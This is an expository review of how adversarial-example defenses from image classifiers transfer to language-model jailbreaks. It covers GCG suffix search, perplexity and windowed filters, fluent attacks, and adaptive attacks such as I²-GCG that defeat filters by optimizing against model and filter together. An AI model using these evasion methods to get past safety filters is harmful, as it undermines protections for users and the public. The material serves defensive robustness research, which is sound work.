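# Image-classifier adversarial defenses applied to language model jailbreaks

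## Attacks on image classifiers and on language models

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, neural networks that assign a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture. Biggio et al. and Szegedy et al. described the weakness in 2013. Over the next ten years, researchers proposed many defenses, most of which other researchers soon broke. Researchers usually tested these defenses on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

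Language models have a related weakness. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for harmful content, but a prompt called a jailbreak can make a model produce it anyway. At first, people wrote jailbreaks by hand. In 2023, researchers showed that a computer could find them by numerical search, much as it finds adversarial images, and defenders responded by adapting the image defenses to text. How well those defenses transfer depends on what the two kinds of attack have in common.

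### Small changes to an image

Suppose a classifier labels an image $x$ correctly. The attacker looks for a second image $x'$ that the classifier gets wrong, with $D(x, x') \leq \epsilon$, where $D$ measures distance and $\epsilon$ is a small number. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defenses, gives this definition. For images, $D$ is commonly an $\ell_p$ norm of the difference between the two. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and $\ell_0$ counts how many values changed. A common limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which lets each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the two images look the same to a person.

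The bound rests on the assumption that so small a change cannot alter what the picture shows, so the original label is still correct. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers face no such limit. They defend the bound as a well-defined exercise, and add that a model that fails under it will almost certainly also fail against an attacker without that limit.

Finding $x'$ is an optimization problem. A classifier has a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label $y$. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters $\theta$. The attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and raises the loss by adjusting the pixels. Since pixel values vary continuously, one backward pass through the network yields the gradient, which tells the attacker in which direction to move every pixel at once. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this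 in small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes, and $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest permitted image when a step goes too far.

PGD needs only a few steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used seven steps per image to train a defended network on CIFAR-10 and twenty in their hardest test of it. The extra steps helped the attacker little, lowering the network's accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%. They also started the search from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final loss values were close together. From this they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better than PGD. PGD remains the standard benchmark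 attack on image models, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

### Testing a defense against someone who knows it

Random testing is a poor measure of security. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker searches for it deliberately. Researchers therefore test a defense with the strongest attack they can devise and assume the attacker is well informed. In a white-box test the attacker knows the whole system, in a gray-box test only part of it, and in a black-box test the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. The preference for white-box tests comes from cryptography, where, under Kerckhoffs' principle, a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except a small, replaceable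 secret such as a key.

In a good test, the attacker must use their knowledge of the defense. An adaptive attack is one designed specifically for a defense after that defense is complete. A static test set, by contrast, is a fixed collection of attacks made without regard to the defense. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) call security against an attacker who is unaware of the defense "not useful" and note that many published schemes had already achieved it.

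They were severe because PGD needs a good gradient, and a defense can defeat it just by spoiling that gradient. The misclassified images still exist within the bound, but the attacker can no longer find them in the usual way. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this condition obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and showed how to get around it.

Some defenses pass the image through an operation that has no useful derivative. Guo and colleagues compressed images or rebuilt them from patches of clean ones, and reported more than 60% accuracy under attack for their best variants on ImageNet. Athalye and colleagues reduced that accuracy to zero by running the operation normally on the forward pass and treating it on the backward pass as if it left the image unchanged, which is nearly true of a transformation that preserves the picture. Other defenses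 add randomness. Xie and colleagues resized and padded each image at random, reported 32.8% accuracy against their strongest attack, and dismissed an attack over the full range of random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging the gradient over many random draws reduced that accuracy to zero as well. A third group of defenses puts the image through a computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean the image first, had a reported accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10, which fell to 9% when the attackers substituted a simpler function on the backward pass.

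These cases came from a survey of nine defenses at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partially, within the limits the defenders had set. The other two defenses trained the network on adversarial examples, and the new attacks did not refute their claims. The more robust of the two, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at the usual perturbation bound.

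### Searching for a string of tokens

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that uses these probabilities. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends an automatically chosen string of tokens, called the adversarial suffix.

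What GCG optimizes is the beginning of the answer. The attacker writes down an opening in which the model agrees to the request and repeats it, and the search then looks for the suffix that makes this opening most probable. In symbols, it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p\left(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}\right)$$

where $x_{1:n}$ are the tokens of the prompt, suffix included, and $x^{\star}$ are the $H$ tokens of the desired opening. The rest of the answer does not enter the formula. Zou and colleagues relied on an observation from handwritten jailbreaks: a model that has begun to comply usually goes on complying.

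Suffixes are harder to optimize than images because tokens are discrete. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can only change a token by replacing it with another. The attacker can still compute a gradient because the model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. However, the gradient describes the effect of very small changes to those numbers, so it only roughly predicts the effect of replacing a whole token. Trying every suffix is infeasible because Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ different suffixes of 20 tokens. Even a single replacement at one of the 20 positions offers 640,000 possibilities. GCG therefore uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, samples 512 candidates from the shortlist, runs the model on each one, and keeps the best.

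Attacking a language model therefore takes far more computation than attacking an image classifier. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 model evaluations, for one 20-token suffix. An image attack needs about ten gradient steps, so the ratio is about 25,000 evaluations to one gradient step. A gradient step takes a few times as much computation as a plain evaluation, which narrows the gap somewhat, but the language model is also far larger than a CIFAR-10 classifier, which widens it.

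GCG outperformed earlier text optimizers. Zou and colleagues tested whether each method could make Vicuna-7B, a small open model, output an exact harmful string. GCG succeeded in 88% of cases, while AutoPrompt, a very similar method that chooses in advance which position to change at each step, succeeded in 25%. PEZ and GBDA, which search in a continuous space and then convert the result into tokens, never succeeded. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG reached 57% and AutoPrompt 3%.

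The suffixes also worked on models that the attackers could not inspect. Zou and colleagues optimized a few suffixes on open models and tried them on 388 harmful requests. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of the requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. An attacker may therefore run one search and reuse the result against many requests and several models, which reduces the computation needed per attack.

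The same group compiled AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions, to measure the success of attacks. Two later benchmarks have partly replaced it. HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues (2024), is a standardized framework for comparing automated attacks and model refusals. JailbreakBench, which Robey (2024) describes in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, contains 100 harmful behaviors in ten categories.

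### What changes with language

The bound $\epsilon$ has no natural counterpart in text. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, attribute this to the property the defender wants to protect. A classifier's correct output depends on its input. Replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog changes the correct label, so an attack on the cat picture only counts if the altered picture still shows a cat. A chat model should never give certain answers, whatever the prompt, so any prompt that obtains one is a successful attack, however long or strange.

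Someone attacking an image classifier wants a picture that looks normal to people. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that nobody inspects the prompts of a language model, so an attacker gains little by hiding the attack. The only hard limit is the context length, the amount of text that the model can read at once, and it is usually too large to matter. GCG can therefore use any string that works, but these strings are typically gibberish, which a defender may be able to recognize.

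Success is also harder to define for attacks on language models. A classifier's answer can be checked against the label, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Early tests, including those by Jain and colleagues, counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases. Later work mostly uses another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues criticize both methods. Many scoring schemes count any answer that is not a refusal, even a harmless one. An attack may fool the judge along with the target, and a defense that includes a filter similar to the judge can score nearly perfectly even if it is ineffective where the judge is wrong. Attack success rates from papers with different scoring rules are therefore only loosely comparable.

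In a shorter workshop version of the paper, Rando and colleagues report the view that jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler than adversarial images, because the defender has to prevent one kind of behavior in all contexts, while a classifier must find the right label in each context. This view has some merit, since a chat system can decline a suspicious prompt. But a system that declines everything is useless, and more cautious systems usually refuse some harmless requests, a problem known as over-refusal.

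Computation does limit attacks on language models. Jain and colleagues propose replacing the $\ell_p$ bound with a budget of model evaluations, and counting a defense as valuable if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs. This departs from the rules of the image field, where Athalye and colleagues had written that an artificial limit on the attacker's computing power is not meaningful, because a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Jain and colleagues answer that attacks on language models are much slower to begin with, since optimizing a single string can take hours on several graphics processors. A tenfold increase is trivial for an attack that lasts a second but may be prohibitive for one that lasts a day. Still, a budget is a much less stable measure than a norm, because hardware gets cheaper, search methods improve, and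 the computation spent on a suffix that transfers between models is spread over many uses.

A fixed budget of evaluations also indirectly limits the length of a suffix attack. Each added token enlarges the space of possible strings, so the search covers a smaller share of it, and a longer suffix is not necessarily a stronger one. For images, a larger allowed perturbation can only help the attacker, and it requires no extra search.

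Jain and colleagues also depart from the image field on how much access the attacker should have. They treat white-box robustness as an aspiration and recommend focusing on gray-box tests, in which the attacker does not have the parameters of the model or its filters. Companies keep these secret in practice, and an attacker who had a model's parameters could remove its safety training by further training, without needing a jailbreak. The difference from the older rules is smaller than it looks, because Athalye and colleagues also allowed defenders to keep the weights secret, provided that the attacker knew the architecture and training method and could query the system.

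### The first systematic carry-over

In early September 2023, about five weeks after GCG appeared, Jain and colleagues published a study testing language-model versions of the three main families of image defense. For detection, they used a filter on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. For preprocessing, they had another model paraphrase the prompt, or split its tokens into smaller pieces. They also tested adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks during training. On images, attackers had already broken detectors, even in gray-box settings, and had overcome preprocessing by modifying the optimization. Adversarial training was considered the strongest defense available.

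Jain and colleagues used GCG to optimize a 20-token suffix jointly on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B for 500 steps. This took 513,000 model evaluations across the two models, or 2 × 500 × 513, presumably 512 candidates and one further pass per step on each model. They estimate that such attacks require five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in vision, which is consistent with the ratio of 513,000 evaluations to the one to five gradient computations they consider sufficient for an image. They measured the side effects of each defense with AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model follows ordinary instructions. They also tried adaptive attacks against the filter and the preprocessing defenses.

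The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and some had little safety training. Without any attack, Vicuna answered 5% of the harmful requests, Guanaco 31% and Alpaca 95%. With the suffix, Vicuna answered 79% and Guanaco 96%, while ChatGLM-6B and MPT-7B-Chat, which the attackers had not used to optimize the suffix, stayed at 4% and 12%. The study's evidence about defenses therefore comes mostly from Vicuna and, to a lesser degree, Guanaco.

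Filtering and paraphrasing worked well and adversarial training hardly helped, the reverse of the usual pattern for images. Jain and colleagues saw two possible explanations. Filters and preprocessing might really be stronger for text than for images, perhaps because an attacker who can only exchange whole tokens has too little freedom to satisfy two aims at once, such as breaking the model and looking like normal prose. Or the optimizers of 2023 might simply have been weak, in which case the defenses would resemble the obfuscated gradients of 2018, hindering the search for dangerous prompts without removing them. Their experiments could not separate the two explanations, since GCG would fail under either. They therefore considered the most important open question to be whether anyone could develop much better text optimizers, and wrote that success would return language model security to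 a state more like that of computer vision.

Optimizers have improved moderately over three years of work. *Mask-GCG* (2025) lists several successors that reduce the computation GCG needs, for example by using a small draft model to screen candidates. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) report higher success rates in less optimization time from a search that follows many short paths instead of one long one. The most careful comparison is in *TROPT*, where Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) ran 14 optimizers on each of four open models, with roughly the computation of one original GCG run each time, and ranked them by the lowest loss they reached. The best, a GCG variant called PAL, had an average rank of about 3, compared with about 4.5 for GCG itself. A version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers averaged about 5, close to GCG. Ranks do not show how large the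 differences are, but this last result supports Rando and colleagues' remark that discrete optimization of prompts comes close to random search.

On this evidence, the breakthrough that Jain and colleagues asked about has not happened within this family of methods, but attackers have other means. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared ways of strengthening a jailbreak on one model and found that a handwritten prompt template succeeded most often, with most of its effect coming from the template and little from the optimized tokens. In 2025, Rando and colleagues judged that human experts still found worse failures than automated search did, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used human attackers alongside several kinds of search in a large retest of defenses published that year.

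## Perplexity filters

GCG suffixes are usually gibberish, so a defender can measure how improbable each prompt is and reject those above a threshold, without changing the language model. These filters are detectors, which had a poor record on images before anyone tried them on text.

### Detection on images

By 2017, researchers had found no reliable way to make classifiers label adversarial images correctly, and several groups had turned to the seemingly easier task of detecting and rejecting them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten such detectors from seven papers and defeated them all. Detectors that were themselves neural networks did worst. Each detector was tested against an attacker who was unaware of it, one who knew it completely, and one who knew the method but not the trained parameters. Even against the unaware attacker,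 six did much worse than their designers believed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. Against the fully informed attacker, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

One of the ten closely resembles a perplexity filter. Feinman and colleagues estimated how likely an image was, given the training images with the same label, and rejected images with a low likelihood. On CIFAR-10 this failed without any special effort by the attacker, because 80% of the adversarial images had a higher likelihood score than the originals. On MNIST the detector did catch ordinary attacks, so Carlini and Wagner added a penalty to the quantity that the attack minimizes:

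$$\ell_2(x') = \max\left(-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x') - m,\ 0\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{KDE}(x')$ is the estimated likelihood of the altered image and $m$ is the median of $-\log \mathrm{KDE}$ over the training images. The penalty drops to zero once the altered image has a higher estimated likelihood than half of the training images, after which the attack only has to fool the classifier. The attack evaded the detector but required larger changes to the images, averaging 3.81 in the $\ell_2$ norm instead of 2.05.

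The attack's success depended heavily on the exact form of the penalty. Another detector ran the network many times with random parts switched off and rejected images on which the predictions varied. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it by merging the classifier and detector into a single function, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. After they rewrote the loss, 98% of the attacks succeeded, so testing only the first attack would have made the defense seem to work.

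*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a theoretical reason for the poor record. Suppose a detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$, meaning that it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within $\epsilon$ of it. Then one can build a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust at $\epsilon/2$. Given an image altered by at most $\epsilon/2$, the classifier runs the detector and uses its label if it accepts the image. Otherwise, the classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered image for one that the detector accepts, and uses that label. The search always succeeds because the clean image is within this range, and the label is correct because every image in the range is within $\epsilon$ of the clean one. The converse also holds, so the two tasks are equivalent apart from the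 factor of two and the computation the search requires.

The classifier is too slow to use in practice, but the theorem is useful for checking published claims. If a detector has 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, then a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 must exist, and the best known classifier reached only about 79%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. He argues that even a slow classifier of that quality would be surprising, because the evidence suggests that robustness is limited more by data than by computation.

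The theorem does not establish how hard jailbreaks are to detect, because it assumes a distance bound, which text lacks, and a clean input that the detector must accept. A chat system can reject a harmful request with or without its suffix. Detection could therefore be easier for text, but only testing could show whether it is.

### Log-perplexity and windows

A language model gives each token of a prompt a probability based on the tokens before it. The log-perplexity of a prompt with $n$ tokens is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities:

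$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20 and the log-perplexity about 3. The filter rejects a prompt whose score exceeds a threshold $T$. The defender can compute the score with the chat model itself or with a small separate model such as GPT-2.

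Perplexity is especially well suited to detecting gibberish. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) points out that it is the optimal statistic for deciding whether a text comes from the reference model or from tokens picked uniformly at random. Random picking makes all strings of the same length equally likely, so only the model's probability for the text can distinguish the two cases. This argument roughly applies to GCG suffixes, which are close to random tokens, but not to suffixes designed to be readable.

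Averaging over the whole prompt creates a weakness. Take an invented prompt of 180 ordinary tokens, each with a negative log-probability of 3, followed by a 20-token suffix at 9 per token. The average is

$$\frac{180 \cdot 3 + 20 \cdot 9}{200} = 3.6,$$

which may well pass. With only 20 ordinary tokens before the same suffix, the average would be 6. The attacker can thus hide a suffix by putting it in a long prompt.

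A windowed filter cuts the prompt into short pieces and rejects it if any piece scores too high. A ten-token window inside an adversarial suffix scores 9 however long the rest of the prompt is. The window length still matters, because a ten-token suffix can fall across two windows, five tokens in each, and both then score only 6.

### The first tests on language models

Weeks after GCG appeared, *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, August 2023) ran the published GCG code against Vicuna-7B and scored the resulting prompts with GPT-2. Generating 1,407 prompts from 67 harmful requests took 50 hours on one graphics processor. Nearly 90% of the prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. All were above 200 except some that still had the search's placeholder suffix, and Alon and Kamfonas did not count those as attacks.

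Harmless prompts made filtering difficult because some of the roughly 175,000 that Alon and Kamfonas collected had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks. These were mostly single words or short phrases, often with code, mathematics, misspellings or words from other languages. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, and adding one letter at the end raises it to 1,045. A filter set at 997, the best single threshold that Alon and Kamfonas found, would reject the sentence with the typo.

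Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on the perplexity and length of the prompt. Length helps because a suffix attack contains a complete request plus the suffix, so it is never very short. On the test set the classifier scored 94.2% on F2, a measure that weights missed attacks more heavily than false alarms, compared with 87.2% for a plain perplexity threshold of 1,000. It caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people, which read like normal text and have normal perplexity. The GCG prompts were a static test set, and Alon and Kamfonas expected that an attacker who optimized for low perplexity would produce prompts with lower perplexity than these.

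Jain and colleagues tested that case a few days later. They computed perplexity with the target model itself and set the threshold at the highest value of any harmful request in AdvBench, so that none of these requests would trigger the filter without a suffix. The suffixes that had succeeded on 79% of requests to Vicuna and 96% to Guanaco never passed the filter. Across five models, the highest pass rate was 1%.

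The plain filter flagged an average of 6.3% of harmless instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The rates varied widely between models, from 2.5% to 16% for the windowed filter. Jain and colleagues considered the loss of about one harmless request in ten untenable. Carlini and Wagner had asked designers of detectors to report their results at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is far lower. Since attacks are rare, even a moderate false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than detections. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a filter that flags 9% of harmless prompts raises about 90 false alarms for every attack it catches.

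For the adaptive attack, Jain and colleagues gave GCG a second aim:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

The first term rewards the opening of a compliant answer, the second rewards low perplexity, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The optimizer could not satisfy both. At $\alpha = 0.1$, nearly all prompts passed the plain filter but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and at higher values of $\alpha$ the suffix worked no better than no suffix. Jain and colleagues remarked that one would expect an optimizer to solve such a combined objective quickly on images.

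In the same experiments, simply shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 noticeably weakened the defense. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the attack succeeded on 52% of requests without a filter, up from 32%, and 32% of the prompts passed the windowed filter, up from 17%. A prompt had to do both to break the defended model, so at most about a third did.

### Attacks that keep perplexity low

Over the next year, attackers made fluency part of the search for suffixes. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) links growing interest in such attacks directly to the filters. AutoDAN, by Zhu and colleagues, writes the suffix from left to right and scores each new token for its effect on the model and its readability. AdvPrompter trains a small language model to write suffixes, and BEAST uses beam search, a standard way of generating likely text.

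Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, tested how well the filter still works against these methods. They combined 1,012 attack prompts, 200 of them from GCG, with 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have similar perplexities to the fluent attacks. On Llama-2-7B, whole-prompt perplexity separated the two groups no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This follows almost directly from how they chose the harmless prompts, half of which came from a multilingual collection, but it does show that enough ordinary prompts exist in that perplexity range to match the attacks. The best windowed filter had an F1 score of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for flagging every prompt. F1 balances missed attacks against false alarms.

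Fluent attacks succeed less often, however. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) compared five attacks on ten open models. On average, BEAST succeeded on 10% of requests and PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite the request in natural language, on 13%. The strongest attack, PRS, wraps the request in a handwritten template and improves a suffix by random search. It succeeded on 89%, but its suffixes were gibberish and a filter removed them. It was unclear whether such an attack could be changed to pass the filter.

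Boreiko and colleagues built a simple filter that calculates perplexity over a window of eight tokens, using counts of adjacent token pairs from a text collection of about a trillion tokens. They set the threshold so that 99.9% of natural text passed. Then they adapted each attack to the filter. For GCG and PRS, they limited the search to replacements that kept the prompt below the threshold, rather than adding a second term to the objective.

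| Average attack success over ten models | No filter | Adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

The AutoDAN in this comparison is a genetic algorithm that recombines promising prompts, not Zhu's method of the same name. The filter stopped PRS and GCG almost completely until they were adapted to it. The adapted versions lost little of their effectiveness and did better than the attacks designed for fluency. The loss was larger on some models, such as Llama-2-7B, where PRS's success rate fell from 82% to 63% and GCG's from 36% to 24%.

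Boreiko and colleagues conclude that the low attack success rates reported by Jain and colleagues had created "a false sense of security". Jonas Geiping is an author of both papers. Some of the difference in results must come from how strict the filters were, since one let through 99.9% of natural text and the other flagged about 9% of harmless prompts. But a filter has to be lenient to be usable, so the more lenient one is the more relevant test.

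The outcomes probably differed because the attacks handled the filter differently. A filter only checks whether a prompt's perplexity is above or below a threshold. The perplexity term that Jain and colleagues added kept pushing the search toward more fluent text even when the prompt would already have passed, which made it harder to find one that jailbroke the model. A search that only discards prompts above the threshold avoids this problem, as did Carlini and Wagner's 2017 penalty, which fell to zero once the image looked natural enough.

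### Attacking the model and the filter together

The most severe result comes from *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Its attack, I²-GCG, treats the model and its defense as a single system and searches for a 20-token suffix that makes the system comply. The attack was tested with 50 AdvBench requests on Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. With full knowledge of the perplexity filter, it reduced robustness (the share of requests that the defended system refused) to 0% on all three models.

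Chen and colleagues also ran six attacks, including their own, that were made without knowledge of the defense. Each cell in the table gives the model's robustness first without the filter and then with it.

| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0% → 72% | 48% → 96% | 34% → 82% |
| MAC | 0% → 24% | 2% → 46% | 6% → 88% |
| I-GCG | 0% → 96% | 4% → 100% | 0% → 96% |
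| AutoDAN | 4% → 52% | 80% → 98% | 84% → 98% |
| ICA | 66% → 66% | 100% → 100% | 86% → 86% |
| I²-GCG, filter unknown | 0% → 98% | 0% → 70% | 0% → 100% |
| I²-GCG, filter known | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

When the attacker did not know about the filter, robustness was mostly between 70% and 100%. The lowest value, 24%, came from MAC, a variant of GCG. The filter made no difference to ICA, which places made-up examples of compliance, written in ordinary language, in the prompt. In the last two rows, the same method failed on every request to Llama-3-8B when the attacker did not know about the filter and succeeded on every request when the attacker did.

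Chen and colleagues counted refusals by matching a fixed list of phrases, as Jain and colleagues had done, so the scoring method does not explain the difference between the two studies. A robustness of 0% means that none of the system's responses contained a phrase on the list, but some of those responses may have been harmless.

Three other defenses did no better under the same attack. One places examples of refusals in the prompt, another adds a reminder to behave safely, and a third adds a protective text found by optimization. Robustness fell to 0% for each defense on all three models, except for the optimized text on Llama-2-7B, which kept 2%. Like the perplexity filter, these defenses are deterministic, so they always treat the same prompt the same way. The attack was much less effective against randomized defenses, possibly just because randomness obstructs the search.

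Chen and colleagues tested what made the attack effective by removing one component at a time, on Llama-3-8B with the perplexity filter. The full attack succeeded on 88% of requests in 100 steps and on 99.3% in 500. Success after 100 steps fell to 8% when the search ignored the filter and optimized against the model alone. It fell to 9.3% when the search did not ensure that the model would read exactly the optimized tokens, since an extra space can change how text is split. It fell to 36% when every search started from scratch instead of from the suffix found for the previous request. Choosing candidates by gradient, as the original GCG does, reduced it to 43%, so using the gradient made the attack less effective.

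These numbers help explain the 2023 result. Jain and colleagues had left open whether filters are stronger for text or the optimizers were too weak. For perplexity filters, the evidence now favors weak optimizers. Prompts that passed the filter and broke the model existed, but the 2023 search failed to find them. A hundred steps with at most 512 candidates each come to about 51,000 candidates per request, a tenth of the 513,000 model evaluations that Jain and colleagues allowed. Even the searches that started from scratch broke a third of the requests within that limit. The newer searches therefore succeeded mainly because they handled the filter differently and changed details such as the exact match of tokens, rather than because they used more computation. This is compatible with the modest progress of text optimizers on undefended models.

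The evidence on strict windowed filters is incomplete. Chen and colleagues tested a filter based on Alon and Kamfonas, who scored whole prompts. The evidence against windowed filters comes mainly from Boreiko and colleagues, whose window had a lenient threshold. A strict windowed filter might resist attacks better, but it would also reject many harmless prompts.

### Remaining uses

A perplexity filter still stops unmodified GCG output, with little downside. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* gives an example from outside jailbreaking. Some model owners plant secret prompts, or fingerprints, that let them recognize a stolen copy by its answers, and one scheme generates these prompts with a method based on GCG. Someone running a stolen copy can avoid exposure by refusing improbable queries. In the paper's test, perplexity separated 128 such prompts from real user queries almost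 perfectly. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, report some success using perplexity to detect short phrases that students or developers might append to a text to fool an AI grader.

This protection works against people who copy a published suffix or run the published code unchanged. It does not work against jailbreaks written by people, fluent attacks, or anyone who adapts the search to the filter. Secrecy probably adds little, because the idea is well known and an attacker can estimate perplexity with any open model. The extra work that a filter demands has some value, but Boreiko and colleagues warn against relying on it. They measured perplexity with token pairs rather than a neural network partly because a filter that is slow to compute makes attacks slow to test, so it can look secure when it isn't.

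Given the false alarms, Jain and colleagues suggested that a system should not reject flagged prompts outright but pass them to other defenses, or use the flags to identify malicious users. Later detectors fit this role better. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* marks individual suspicious tokens instead of judging the whole prompt. Alshaalan and Rodrigues track the model's uncertainty about the next token, its entropy, as it reads the prompt. They express each value as a deviation $Z_t$ from what is typical for the system prompt, the fixed instructions that come before the user's text, and keep a running sum:

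$$W_t = \max(0,\ W_{t-1} + Z_t)$$

In ordinary text the deviations tend to cancel, and the sum keeps returning to zero. A suffix that raises the entropy over many tokens makes the sum grow until it crosses a threshold and triggers an alarm. On Llama-2-7B the detector had an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best windowed filter, and about 80% of the alarms fell inside the suffix. None of the attacks in the benchmark was designed against this detector, so the results are little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows about it. As a first stage before LLaMA Guard, a larger language model trained to recognize harmful content, it reduced calls to that model by 17% to 22% on mostly harmless traffic without making detection worse.

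## Trained detectors around the model

Perplexity filters miss jailbreaks written in ordinary prose. To catch these, developers can train a separate classifier to recognize harmful content. The classifier scores the user's prompt, the model's answer, or the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). If the score exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the exchange.

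Trained detectors around language models descend from the image detector networks that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017. Those networks looked for traces of tampering, but an attacker who only wanted a wrong label could use any altered image that left no such trace. Someone jailbreaking a chat model usually wants the information in the answer, so a classifier that checks the answer looks for something the attacker needs. The attacker can still have the model disguise the answer, but this often makes the answer worse.

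Unlike a perplexity filter, a detector that classifies text by its meaning needs a definition of harm. Harmful and harmless requests can also be very similar. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note that requests for help with a cyberattack closely resemble common requests for help defending against one.

### Training a classifier from written rules

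*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, is the most detailed published account of such a system. The system starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining how to acquire restricted chemicals.

A language model without refusal training then writes requests in each category, with harmful and harmless answers. Other steps translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model generates new attacks. A pool of harmless text from contractors helps limit false alarms. The method resembles adversarial training, but it trains the detector instead of the chat model. To cover a new danger, developers edit the list and generate new training data.

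The 2025 system has two classifiers, both of them language models that Anthropic trained further for this task. The input classifier scores the whole prompt. The output classifier scores the answer after every token, so the system can stop an answer partway through. The training labels, however, apply only to complete answers, so the output classifier has to learn to predict from the beginning of an answer whether the whole will be harmful. Its loss is

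$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\ p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

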